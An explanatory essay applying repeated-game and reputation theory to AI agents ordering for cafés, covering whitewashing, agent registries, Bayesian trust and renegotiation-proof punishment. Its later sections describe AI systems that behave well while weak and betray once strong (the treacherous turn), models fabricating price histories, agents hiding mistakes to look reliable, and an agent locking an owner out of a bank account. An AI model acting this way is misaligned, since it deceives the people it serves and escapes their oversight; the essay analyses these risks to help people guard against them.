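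Agents that wrote reflections on the game lost 8.3 points of cooperation after round 14, compared with 2.7 points for agents that did not. The reflections stayed in the prompt when the history changed, so an agent could still read its earlier argument for defecting. The gap was almost as wide when Monoli and colleagues left the history unchanged, which suggests that the reflections hardened the agents' behaviour either way. An operator who wants an agent to forget a dispute has to remove the agent's notes about it as well as the original messages.

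### What to store, share and let lapse

The owner should keep the complete log of orders, invoices and audits, but should not show an agent all of it every week. To decide whether to trust a supplier, an agent needs to see the last few dealings, any unsettled debts, and the proven offences that still count, each with its date and the amount involved. The owner should have this summary prepared from the log rather than from the agent's own reflections.

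Both sides should see the same entries and know how long each will last, because a punishment the agent does not expect cannot deter it. Sharing proven offences with other clients makes the deterrent much stronger, as long as the record stays attached to the agent. If three other clients of the same size would also drop the agent, the padded holiday order would cost its firm $120 a week instead of $30, and two weeks of memory would be enough instead of nine. But a false entry would do four times the damage, so the agent's firm needs a way to contest entries before the owner shares them.

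How long an offence should stay on record depends on how often the owner catches one. If the owner detects only half of padded orders, the loss after detection has to be $400 rather than $200, and the entry must last 24 weeks. Keeping it longer adds little deterrence and delays the return to normal trade. An unconfirmed suspicion should lapse much sooner, since a supplier's misprint can make an honest agent look guilty.

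## Check that the record stays attached to the agent

Memory deters an agent from cheating only if its record follows it into later dealings. Suppose the owner catches the agent padding the holiday order and stops using it. A month later, the same firm offers the cafés a new ordering agent with a different name and no history, a tactic economists call whitewashing. If the owner hires it, the firm has lost only about $106 of business, less than the $200 it gained by cheating.

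Partners also change for innocent reasons. Many agents will trade with a stranger once and never meet it again, so any punishment for defection has to come from someone else.

### Punishment among strangers

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only its own experience. Suppose agents pair off at random every week and can't recognise their partners. Each agent cooperates until a partner defects on it, then defects against everyone. The victim of one defection defects on its next partner, that partner does the same, and the defections spread until they reach the agent that started them.

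The cheat earns 3 from every partner that the contagion has not reached and 1 from the others, so it is ahead of an honest agent until about half the population is defecting. *A tractable analysis of contagious equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2013) derives exact expressions for payoffs during contagion. The table uses a simpler approximation that follows the average spread in the running example at δ = 0.95.

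| Number of agents | Value of starting to cheat (honesty is worth 40) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 35.5 |
| 16,000 | about 40 |
| 100,000 | 42.6 |

The deterrent weakens slowly as the population grows. The number of defecting agents roughly doubles each week at first, so a population ten times as large delays the punishment by only three or four weeks. But above about 16,000 agents, the delay is long enough that an agent gains by cheating.

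A patient agent whose partner has just defected may also prefer to keep cooperating rather than retaliate, because this can slow the contagion. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this problem by softening the punishment, for example with a public random draw that occasionally restarts cooperation for everyone. His version also works with small amounts of noise.

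Contagion works less well in the trust game. An owner cheated by one agent has no reason to distrust the next, because nearly all the others are still honest. Handing over the work still earns the owner almost 2 on average, compared with 1 for doing it alone, so the owner never passes the punishment on. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) explains this problem for buyers and sellers and describes a solution by Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz. Their solution adds a long opening phase in which nobody reacts to cheating. When it ends, a buyer who was cheated can believe that the cheating began long ago and has already spread. Real clients are unlikely to coordinate on such a plan.

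### Why large groups need names

Wolitzky considers the early results on contagion too optimistic because they assume that every player is rational. If each agent instead has a small, fixed chance of being one that always defects, the average payoff in a large enough anonymous population falls almost to the payoff for mutual defection, however patient the agents are.

If a population has 50 such defectors and one normal agent imitates them, the others face what looks like a population with 51. In a large population, 50 and 51 defectors are about equally likely, so the others can hardly react to the difference. The imitator gains a point in every encounter and loses almost nothing, so the normal agents have no good reason to cooperate either.

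If agents can recognise each other, each can play grim trigger separately with every partner. In a population of N agents, the chance of meeting the same partner in a given week is 1/(N − 1), so at δ = 0.95 an agent that cheats gains 1 and loses an average of 19/(N − 1) in later weeks. This deters cheating in groups of up to 20 agents. In much larger groups, recognising partners is not enough, because an agent learns about only one partner a week and would take too long to keep track of everyone.

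Gossip can solve this problem. If partners share their opinions of everyone else before they trade, each can learn about the whole population from one conversation. Wolitzky reports that patient players can then sustain cooperation in far larger groups. A shared record has a similar effect. Kandori proved a folk theorem for communities where each member has a label, such as a reputation or a licence, updated by a fixed rule.

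### Gossip among language models

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tested whether gossip has this effect on language models. Nine agents built on the same model played 36 rounds of the donation game. Each pair met only once, so nobody could repay a partner directly. In each round, a donor could give up 1 point to give the recipient 5. In the gossip condition, the recipient then posted a public message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The agents were instructed to maximise their own long-term payoffs, with a discount factor of 0.99. In theory, gossip can sustain cooperation in this game when the discount factor is at least 1/5.

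The table shows how often donors gave. In the first two conditions, the agents were told that the game would go on indefinitely.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip with a known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |

The first four models behaved much as the theory predicts. They gave nothing when nobody would hear about it, gave often when everyone would, and stopped giving when they knew which round was the last. GPT-4o mini kept giving even with a known end, as it did in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. The averages for Kimi K2 and Qwen3 are imprecise because there were only five runs, and their results varied widely.

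Some of the gossip was false. One Qwen3 agent publicly accused a donor of defecting when the donor had cooperated. The researchers also added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. Most of the models still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. Cooperation dropped sharply when agents could post only a 1 or a 0, with no agreed meaning.

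Every agent in this experiment kept its name throughout, so a defector could not escape criticism by returning under a new name, as it could in most online markets.

### Free names and distrusted newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when players can freely take new names. Each payoff is 1 lower than in the running example. Players meet random partners, and newcomers replace some players each round. Everyone can look up the full history of every name. If names are permanent, partners can sustain cooperation by defecting for one round against anyone who has just cheated. If players can change names freely, a cheat can return under a new name, and nobody can tell it from a real newcomer.

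Newcomers must therefore be worse off than agents with a good record. Suppose clients give no work to any new name for a set number of weeks, during which an agent earns 1 a week instead of 2.

| Weeks of distrust | Value of cheating and changing names whenever trusted (honesty is worth 40) | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 | 40.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 34.0 | 1.95 |

As with short punishments, a one-week wait is not quite enough at δ = 0.95, two weeks are enough, and the padded holiday order requires nine. But every honest newcomer has to wait just as long. Over two weeks it loses almost a tenth of the 20 points it would gain by working for the cafés, and over nine weeks its firm loses about $222. The clients also go without help in those weeks.

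Clients can reduce the loss by distrusting newcomers for one week and choosing at random whether to add a second. A 6% chance of a second week is enough, and it lowers the newcomer's loss from 1.95 to about 1.06 points. The client loses the same amount, so together they lose about 2.1 points.

Friedman and Resnick found a less wasteful method, based on dues. A newcomer cooperates with an established partner, and the partner sometimes defects. When it does, the newcomer loses 2 points but the partner gains 1, so the pair loses only 1. Because a loss of 2 is a stronger deterrent, the partner needs to defect only about 53% of the time. This reduces the average waste to about half a point per newcomer, a quarter of what it was before. New sellers on eBay paid a form of dues by accepting lower prices, and in online trading of collectible cards, the person without a reputation had to send a card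 first. The firm behind a new ordering agent could similarly offer a discount for the first few weeks.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than dues. A good name has to be worth enough more than a new one to deter cheating, and transferring payoffs from newcomers to veterans creates that difference with the least waste. Everybody could instead defect forever after any defection by anyone, which would make a new name useless without dues, but a single mistake would then end all cooperation. Veterans could also waive the dues after any round without a defection, but with 1,000 players who each make a mistake 1% of the time, such a round would occur only about once in 23,000.

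### What an established name earned on eBay

eBay sellers could whitewash, since anyone with a bad record could register again and start from a score of zero. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured what a seller would lose by doing so. Earlier studies had compared sellers with different scores, but experienced sellers may also write better descriptions and answer questions faster, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the score.

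John Swanson, a postcard dealer and one of the researchers, had a score above 2,000 with one negative rating. He created seven new seller accounts and prepared 200 pairs of similar lots of vintage postcards. A random draw decided which lot in each pair he listed under his established name and which under a new one. Over twelve weeks, he sold 63% of the lots listed under his established name and 56% of those listed under the new names. Counting unsold lots as well as prices, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more.

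That premium deters only modest cheating. Suppose a seller expects to make $500 in sales before a new name earns the same trust as the old one. Dropping the old name then costs the seller about $40, which would deter them from cheating one buyer out of $20 but not from cheating ten in the same week.

In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from some of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings. They then sold 35 more pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair from an account with negative ratings and the other from an account without. The negative ratings had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay, though an experiment this small could easily miss a modest effect. If buyers ignore the first complaints about a newcomer, an agent can cheat more than once under a new name before it has to replace that name.

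### Cheaper ways to admit newcomers

An entry fee can replace the period of distrust. If the firm had to pay $211 to register a new agent a week after padding the holiday order, the fee would cancel the $200 gain. Somebody receives the fee, so it isn't wasted the way lost weeks of work are.

It is hard to set one fee for everyone because players value money differently. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which rich players care a hundred times less about money than poor ones. Players stay for ten rounds on average, so a lifetime of cooperation is worth about 10 points. A fee that deters the rich players from cheating for a gain of 1 point has to be worth more than 100 points to the poor ones, who would then stay away. A registration fee that deters a large AI company could likewise shut out a small one.

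Someone the client already trusts could also vouch for the newcomer. Wolitzky describes a study of informal loans in two shantytowns in Lima, where the value of people's relationships limited how much they could credibly promise to repay. Similarly, a chain of recommendations protects the client only up to the value of its least valuable relationship. Suppose the cafés' bookkeeper recommends the firm. The firm would lose $300 if it fell out with the bookkeeper, and the bookkeeper would lose $150 if it fell out with the cafés. The recommendation then protects the owner against cheating worth up to $150. It would not prevent the padded holiday order, because the firm could take the $200, pay the bookkeeper $150 for the lost client, and keep $50.

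Friedman and Resnick prefer a third solution, in which a trusted issuer checks each applicant's identity and gives each person only one name per market. Anyone may still trade under an ordinary name, but others will distrust it, so honest players choose the permanent kind. Encryption can keep the issuer from learning which name belongs to whom. In their analogy, the applicant seals a chosen name in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The issuer checks the applicant's identity and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the paper inside.

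### What counts as the same AI agent

One name per person is a clear rule because it is usually obvious whether someone is the same person. This is less obvious for an AI agent. If the firm copies the ordering agent, rewrites its prompt, erases its memory or moves it to a newer model, one could reasonably call the result either the same agent or a new one.

Deterrence depends on who gains from cheating and who loses when clients respond. The firm behind the cafés' agent does both, so clients should hold the firm responsible for an offence after any of these changes.

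A good record is harder to carry over, because it is useful only if the agent keeps behaving as it did. A copy with the same model, prompt and tools probably will. A new prompt can change its behavior a great deal. Jung and colleagues found that adding a single sentence changed how Qwen3-8B played. Erasing the agent's memory leaves the model's general tendencies in place but removes any memory of promises it made, so clients should keep those promises in writing. A newer model may behave in ways that nobody has yet observed.

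If clients treated every update as a new agent and withheld work for nine weeks, a firm that updated its model twice a year would go without their work for more than a third of the year. But if clients carried the whole record over, the firm could earn their trust with a careful model and then replace it with a careless one. The owner can instead keep using the updated agent and audit it more often in the first few weeks, which makes cheating riskier.

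### One reputation for many copies

A firm can run many copies of an agent, and clients can choose to judge them together. Suppose n copies each serve one client, and all n clients leave if any of them catches its copy cheating. If a copy that cheats is caught with probability q, the firm has no reason to let one copy cheat when

T − R ≤ n × qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ)

In the running example, an agent gains 1 by cheating and has a 1% chance of being detected. A client that acts alone cannot deter cheating, because the agent's expected loss is 0.19. If six clients act together, the expected loss is 1.14, which is more than the gain.

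However, the firm could have all n copies cheat in the same week. If detection is certain, the firm gains n(T − R) and loses nδ(R − P)/(1 − δ). The n cancels, so the threshold for δ is 1/2, as for a single copy. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston proved this irrelevance result in 1990 for companies that compete in several markets. As Wolitzky explains, the result holds when the games are identical, their payoffs add up and everyone sees every action.

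Real clients differ, which can make pooling useful. Suppose cheating one client would gain 25 points and cheating another would gain 1. At δ = 0.95, each client can threaten a loss of 19, so the first client alone cannot deter its copy from cheating. Together they can threaten a loss of 38, which exceeds the total gain of 26, so neither copy cheats.

Pooling can also help when detection is uncertain, if clients check their agents independently. If six copies cheat at once and each has a 1% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is about 5.9%. The expected loss is then 1.11 per copy, still enough to deter them. But copies of one model are likely to cheat in the same way, and a trick that fools one client's audit may fool them all. If the audits succeed or fail together, the chance of detection stays at 1% and the expected loss at 0.19 per copy, however many copies there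 are. Clients who share a record should therefore check their agents in different ways.

Sharing a record also multiplies false alarms. If each of ten clients has a 2% chance of a false alarm in a given week, the chance of at least one is 18%. If all ten left over any alarm, an honest firm would soon lose them, so they should leave together only over a proven offence. The threat of all the clients leaving also deters a copy only if it cares about the income the copies share, not just its own earnings.

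### Agent identifiers and registries

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. People dealing with the instance would use the identifier to access relevant information, such as safety certifications. This would help trace an incident, but to deter whitewashing, the identifier also has to lead to someone who will still be there after the session ends.

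Parts of such a system now exist. Under Agent2Agent, a communication standard that Google introduced in 2025, an agent publishes a card listing its provider and skills, and the provider can sign the card. The signature helps a client check who issued the card, but not how the agent has behaved.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, comes closer to a shared record. It has separate registries for identities, clients' feedback and the results of independent checks, and agents have been able to register on Ethereum's main network since January 2026. But an operator can register as many agents as it likes for little more than a transaction fee each, so it can easily replace an agent that has a bad record. It can also create fake clients to praise its agents, a risk noted in the standard. And because each identity is a transferable token, an honest operator can sell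 an identity with a good record to a dishonest one.

Retaliation can also distort feedback when both sides rate each other. Wolitzky cites evidence that eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 often answered a bad rating with one of their own, which can make cheated buyers afraid to complain. In 2008 eBay changed the system so that only sellers received ratings. Where AI agents both buy and sell, a registry could instead hide both ratings until each side has submitted one.

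None of these systems prevents whitewashing unless new identities are scarce or newcomers start at a disadvantage. The café owner can get more protection from an ordinary contract that names the company behind the agent and makes it responsible for every copy and later version. The owner should also check how long the company has existed and what else it would lose by closing, because a firm that can set up a replacement company for a few hundred dollars can easily escape its own record too.

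## Judge what a good record proves

Suppose the cafés' ordering agent comes from an established firm and has a genuine record of accurate invoices. The owner still doesn't know whether it is a commitment type or an opportunist, which might cheat once the incentives weaken.

### Inferring an agent's type from its record

In *Lecture 9*, Wolitzky (2024) defines a player's reputation as what its opponents believe about its type. The opponents update this belief with Bayes' rule, which compares how likely each type was to produce the record they have seen.

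Suppose the owner starts out thinking that the agent is equally likely to be always honest or an opportunist, and then sees ten clean weeks. An honest agent is certain to produce them. An opportunist that lies in 20% of weeks, and that the owner always catches, produces them with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%. The owner's new belief is

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.107) ≈ 0.90

If the opportunist would instead wait for a better opportunity, it is also certain to produce ten clean weeks, so the owner's belief stays at 50%.

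| What an opportunist would do | Its chance of ten clean weeks | Owner's belief that the agent is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Lie in 20% of weeks, with certain detection | 10.7% | 90% |
| Lie in 20% of weeks, with 60% detection | 27.9% | 78% |
| Lie in 20% of weeks, with 5.3% detection | 89.9% | 53% |
| Wait | 100% | 50% |

In the first case, 21 clean weeks would raise the belief to 99%, but in the last case, no number of clean weeks would change it.

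Strong incentives therefore make a good record less informative. In the running example, when detection is certain, an opportunist would lose 19 points of future business to gain 1, so it would be honest every week. The owner can predict that the agent will stay honest under the same conditions but has learned nothing about its type. The owner learns about type only from weeks when an opportunist would have gained more than it lost by cheating.

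In the gossip experiment in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini had almost identical records until they knew which round was the last. Then only GPT-4o mini kept giving. A partner that had seen only the earlier records could not have told the two models apart.

### Why an opportunist builds a good record

An opportunist can benefit from this uncertainty, even in a relationship with a known end. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds and no discounting, in which one player thinks there is a small probability q that the other can only play tit for tat.

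Let the buyer's agent be the one under suspicion, and suppose it is really an opportunist. It is easiest to count payoffs from the 1 point a week that both agents get by defecting. Mutual cooperation is then worth 1 extra point, exploiting the partner is worth 2, and being exploited costs 1. With n weeks left, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the buyer's agent defects on a partner that has just cooperated, it reveals that it is an opportunist. Backward induction then applies, and both defect until the end. The buyer's agent gains at most 2 points this week and nothing afterwards.
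2. The supplier's agent can cooperate until its partner defects. This earns it at least qn − 1, because it gains a point every week against a real tit-for-tat player and loses at most one point to an opportunist. If it has just defected itself, it must first accept a week of retaliation, and it can still earn at least q(n − 1) − 2.
3. By imitating tit for tat, the buyer's agent can stay within 3 points of whatever the supplier's agent earns, so it can expect at least q(n − 1) − 5.
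4. If the buyer's agent cooperates this week, it loses at most 1 point now and can expect at least q(n − 2) − 5 from the remaining weeks. That beats the 2 points from defecting whenever n is greater than 8/q + 2.

With q at 50%, the opportunist plays tit for tat while more than 18 weeks remain, or for the first 34 weeks of a 52-week contract. With q at 10%, the formula gives 82 weeks, so it doesn't guarantee any tit for tat in a one-year contract. But this number doesn't grow with the length of the contract, so in a long enough relationship the opportunist plays tit for tat in most weeks even with q at 1%. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose. In one case where the players should defect only in the last round, the bound allows defection in the last ten.

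The supplier's agent may play along even if it knows that its partner is an opportunist, as long as the partner isn't sure it has been found out. Both then keep up the pretence because they both benefit from it.

The kind of doubt matters, however. If the supplier's agent suspects that its partner enjoys mutual cooperation, but everyone knows that the supplier's agent does not, both defect throughout. If each suspects this of the other, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but there are also equilibria in which they do not. Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and the model appeared to predict their behaviour well.

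David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, used the same idea to resolve Selten's chain-store paradox. Suppose competitors think there is a 1% chance that the chain is a tough type that always starts a price war. With Selten's payoffs, a competitor stays out if it thinks a price war is at least 50% likely. In the last town, the chain can therefore deter a competitor only if the competitor thinks it is at least 50% likely to be tough. One town earlier, 25% is enough, because an opportunistic chain would sometimes fight to protect its reputation. The required probability halves with each earlier town and drops below 1% when seven towns remain.

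The competitors in the first 14 of the 20 towns therefore stay out. An opportunistic chain earns 70 from those towns and can expect 12 from the last six, for a total of 82 instead of the 40 that backward induction predicts. It never has to fight in the first 14 towns, so its record there is no evidence of toughness.

These results depend on which unusual type the players think they might face. Wolitzky notes that a small chance that the chain always accepts competitors would change nothing. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that a long game with a fixed end can support a wide range of outcomes if the type is suitably chosen.

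### How soon honesty earns trust

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a guarantee that needs much less detail. In their model, a patient player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all earlier play. If the opponents think there is any chance that the player always takes the action it would most like to commit to, a sufficiently patient player does almost as well in every equilibrium as if it were committed.

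Suppose the agent serves a different client every week. Each client places either a full order or a small trial order, and chooses the full order only if it thinks the agent is at least 50% likely to be honest that week. The agent earns 2 on a full order and 0 on a trial if it is honest, and 3 on a full order and 1 on a trial if it cheats. At first, clients think there is a 1% chance that the agent is always honest.

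After an honest week, Bayes' rule gives

new reputation = old reputation/probability of honesty that clients expected

If a client thought the agent had less than a 50% chance of acting honestly in a given week, and it does act honestly, its reputation more than doubles. Six such weeks raise it from 1% to more than 64%. A seventh would raise it above 100%, which is impossible, so clients can distrust an agent that always acts honestly in at most six weeks in total, which can come at any time. In general, the maximum number of such weeks is log(starting reputation)/log(confidence that clients require), rounded down. Here, log 0.01/log 0.5 ≈ 6.6, which gives six.

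| Starting reputation | Clients need 50% confidence | Clients need 90% | Clients need 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 weeks | 21 weeks | 229 weeks |
| 1% | 6 weeks | 43 weeks | 458 weeks |
| 0.1% | 9 weeks | 65 weeks | 687 weeks |

The more a client could lose relative to what it could gain, the more confident it must be that an agent is honest before trusting it. A client that gains 1 by trusting an honest agent and loses 1 by trusting a cheat needs 50% confidence, but one that could lose 99 for the same gain needs 99%. A low starting reputation delays trust much less than high stakes do.

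At δ = 0.95, an honest agent does worst when the six weeks of distrust come first, and honesty is then worth 0.95⁶ × 40, or about 29.4. The agent can always choose to stay honest, so it gets at least that much in every equilibrium. This rules out the equilibrium where everyone expects cheating and the agent earns only 20, which the folk theorem could not exclude.

The guarantee is about the agent's payoff, and an opportunist may find a plan with an even higher payoff than constant honesty. Clients also come to expect the agent to be honest next week without necessarily concluding that it is the honest type.

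The argument requires distrustful clients to keep watching the agent work. The example includes trial orders because clients who do their own ordering learn nothing about the agent, and its reputation stays at 1%. Clients may also leave for good. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that if players can end a game early, it may end before the limited number of distrustful rounds has run out.

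Clients can also misread the evidence. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) models clients who see noisy signals and slightly overestimate how good an always-honest agent's results would be. However small, this error can remove the whole benefit of reputation, leaving a patient agent with no more than it could earn if everyone knew it was an opportunist.

For example, suppose clients think an always-honest agent would trigger alarms on 1% of orders, when the true rate is 2%, but correctly expect 2% from an opportunist that is behaving well. After 1,000 honest orders with 20 alarms, a client that started at 50% would be about 98% sure that the agent was an opportunist. More data would make the client more certain of the wrong answer. Vong also shows that reputation still works if some version of the honest type, even an inaccurate one, fits what clients see. Clients should therefore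 measure how often invoices look wrong when nobody has cheated.

### Spending a good reputation on one lie

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The other party becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, which can support a long relationship without a binding contract. But in some situations, that party benefits from exploiting the credibility it has built.

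An opportunistic agent might tell the truth about hundreds of ordinary orders, then lie when the cafés replace all their espresso machines. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would lose only $570 of future business, which is enough to deter it from padding the holiday order but not from padding an equipment order by $1,000. The agent was honest earlier so that the owner would trust it with the larger purchase.

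The owner should therefore estimate, for each past job, what the agent could have gained by cheating and how likely it was to get caught. If cheating would have benefited the agent on balance in three of 200 jobs, those three are the useful evidence about its type. Starting with small jobs and gradually moving to larger ones limits early losses and exposes impatient cheats, but it also gives a patient cheat a reason to wait.

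### Why established reputations fade

If clients see every action, a good reputation can last forever, because a single lie would destroy it. But *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proves that when clients see only noisy signals, an opportunist cannot permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be an equilibrium in a single encounter, because clients eventually learn that it is an opportunist.

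The cause is the strength of the reputation. Suppose clients are 99% sure that an agent is always honest, and think that an opportunist would cheat in 5% of weeks. Alarms occur in 2% of honest weeks and 50% of dishonest ones. An alarm then lowers clients' confidence only from 99% to 97.8%, since they assume it was probably false. The agent can therefore cheat this week with almost no harm to its reputation.

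It can do so again later, but the alarms accumulate. If it cheats in 5% of weeks, the evidence lowers the clients' confidence to 50% after about 418 weeks, or eight years. An agent that handles 1,000 comparable orders a day could reach that point in less than half a day.

This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee, which is about the value of the whole relationship, measured at its start. At δ = 0.95, anything that happens after eight years of weekly trade has almost no effect on that value, though it matters a great deal to the clients who arrive then.

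A rating system can sustain a reputation. *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* (Ekmekci, 2010) models a central body that sees all past signals and announces one of a limited number of ratings, while buyers see only the current rating. If there is some chance that the seller is a suitable commitment type, a well-designed system gives the seller almost the full value of commitment after every history. Buyers with less information can discipline the seller better, because they never accumulate so much favourable evidence that they stop reacting to bad news. Whether the seller benefits depends on the design, however, and Ekmekci also constructs systems that benefit almost all buyers at the seller's expense.

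Uncertainty about whether the agent has changed has a similar effect. Wolitzky's lecture describes a model in which a player's type has a small chance of being redrawn each round. Opponents can then never be completely sure of the player's type, so reputation continues to influence play. Model updates could have the same effect for AI agents, provided clients know the updates happen and keep checking the agents.

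### Acting wrongly to look honest

The desire for a good reputation can also make an honest expert behave badly. In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), this desire destroys everything the expert and its clients could have gained from dealing with each other.

Their expert is a car mechanic. Half of the cars need a new engine and half need a tune-up, but only the mechanic can tell which. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist, the wrong one is worth -2, and staying away is worth 0. A good mechanic wants what the motorist wants, while a bad one replaces every engine. Future motorists see which repairs the mechanic made, but not which repairs the cars needed.

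If motorists start with a 1% suspicion that the mechanic is bad, each new engine doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. With these payoffs, they stop hiring when the suspicion passes two-thirds, which takes eight engines in a row. Suppose a good mechanic has honestly replaced seven engines and sees that the next car needs one too. Replacing it would end the business, but a useless tune-up would prove that the mechanic isn't the bad type, so a patient mechanic does the tune-up.

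The motorist can foresee that after seven engine replacements, even a good mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs, so the motorist stays away. A seventh replacement would therefore end the business, which gives the mechanic the same reason to lie after six. The same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the first car.

Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 10* that if motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved to be good, the mechanic gets no work when δ is above a threshold, which is 3/4 with these payoffs. Without that assumption, the mechanic may get some work, but its average payoff still approaches 0 as δ approaches 1. Patience supports honesty in most of the theory, but here it causes the failure.

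*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) identifies two conditions behind the problem: clients can refuse to take part, and any conduct that would attract them might also look like a sign of a bad type. The problem goes away if the chance that the mechanic is committed to honesty is high enough. With the payoffs above, motorists always hire if that chance is more than one-third. When both commitment types are rare, however, the honest type must be far more common than the bad one.

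The cafés' agent could face the same pressure when the price of milk really rises. An honest high bill looks like padding, so the agent might buy worse milk to keep the bill low. An agent that reports its own mistakes may also look less reliable than one that hides them. In a 2001 model by Stephen Morris, which Wolitzky summarises, even a well-intentioned adviser gives advice that contains no information if they care mostly about being trusted in the future.

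Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can avoid these losses when they all have long-run objectives. An owner who uses the same agent every week can keep it through an unlucky run to learn more about it, which a motorist who visits once has no reason to do. The owner can also record whether each decision was right given the market price that day, so the agent does not have to make a wrong decision to look honest.

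### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme form of waiting in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI system whose goals conflict with its developers' goals may cooperate while it is weak, because they would otherwise correct it or shut it down. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it pursues its own goals. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. If he is right, good behaviour while the system is weak cannot establish how it will behave later.

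Suppose an owner thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent is always honest, a 40% chance that it is an impatient opportunist that would lie in 20% of weeks, and a 10% chance that it is waiting for a better opportunity to lie. The owner catches every lie. After ten clean weeks, these probabilities become about 78%, 7% and 16%. Clean weeks make the impatient type less likely but don't help the owner distinguish the other two, so however long the record becomes, the probability of honesty cannot rise above 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. That may be enough to let the agent order milk, but not for a decision that requires 99% confidence.

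One reply to Bostrom is that AI systems would try to deceive people before they were good at it, and would give themselves away. The made-up price histories in Vending-Bench show that some models don't wait until they can deceive well. Such lies are useful evidence against the models that get caught. But if a developer discards or retrains every version it catches, an agent that waits would still go undetected, just as it would during the ten clean weeks.

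Another reply is that an agent discounts gains it has to wait for. For an agent with δ = 0.95, an opportunity 26 weeks away has to be worth about 3.8 times as much as one available now to justify waiting. For an agent with δ = 0.855, which expects replacement and cares only about its own earnings, it has to be worth about 59 times as much. Frequent replacement therefore makes waiting less attractive, unless the agent's goals extend to what happens after it is gone. But an agent that sees nothing to gain from lying now gives up nothing by waiting.

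By the calculation behind Levine and Fudenberg's bound, clients who start with a 1% belief that the agent is always honest can put the chance of betrayal in the current week above 50% at most six times before a betrayal occurs, and above 1% at most 458 times. Their fear of a betrayal on some unknown date therefore has to fade as weeks pass without one. But this does not help if the betrayal depends on an event that hasn't happened yet, such as the agent gaining access to the firm's bank account.

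Wolitzky describes the corresponding problem for a long-lived client. The client may suspect that the agent will be honest only until it is trusted, and will then betray the client. Weeks of honesty before then can't refute this, because an agent with that plan would behave the same way, so the client can find out only by trusting the agent.

Noise can break this deadlock in the theory, because accidents sometimes put the players in situations their plans would otherwise avoid, and the client learns how the agent behaves there. An owner can create such situations deliberately by giving the agent a larger order at random, when the owner could still bear the loss from a betrayal. This would expose an agent that cheats whenever it gains some extra freedom, but not one that is waiting for control of the bank account, because that agent would handle the larger order honestly.

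## Check that punishment is credible and that the agent cannot escape it

An agent that controlled the cafés' bank account could steal from it and also lock the owner out, and then the owner could no longer punish the agent. The calculations so far have assumed that the owner can take the work away after a betrayal and would do so.

### Punishments that both sides would rather skip

Suppose the owner discovers an overcharge, and the agent's firm apologises and proposes carrying on as before. Grim trigger requires the owner to refuse. But refusing leaves each side with 1 a week, and carrying on would give each 2, so the owner is tempted to accept. An agent that expects the owner to accept has little reason to fear the threat of punishment.

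Subgame perfection does not rule out both sides abandoning the plan together, because it checks only whether one player would gain by departing from it alone. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, proposed a stricter test. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of the futures it prescribes is worse for both players than another future it prescribes. Grim trigger fails this test because it prescribes endless mutual defection after a defection, worth 20 to each player at δ = 0.95, although the same plan includes endless cooperation, worth 40 to each.

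To pass the test, a punishment must hurt the offender without hurting the victim. In the prisoner's dilemma, the offender can cooperate for a week while the victim defects. For example, if the supplier's agent ships bad goods, it ships good ones the next week and the buyer's agent doesn't pay. The offender gets 0 that week and the victim gets 3, and then both cooperate again.

At δ = 0.95, an agent that cheats and then makes amends in this way gets 3 + 0 + 0.95² × 40 = 39.1, less than the 40 it gets by staying honest. It also prefers making amends immediately, worth 38, to refusing for a week and making them later, worth 37.1. The victim expects 41 if it insists on amends and 40 if it forgives, so it insists. These comparisons hold for any δ above 1/2, so two agents can keep cooperating even if they can renegotiate.

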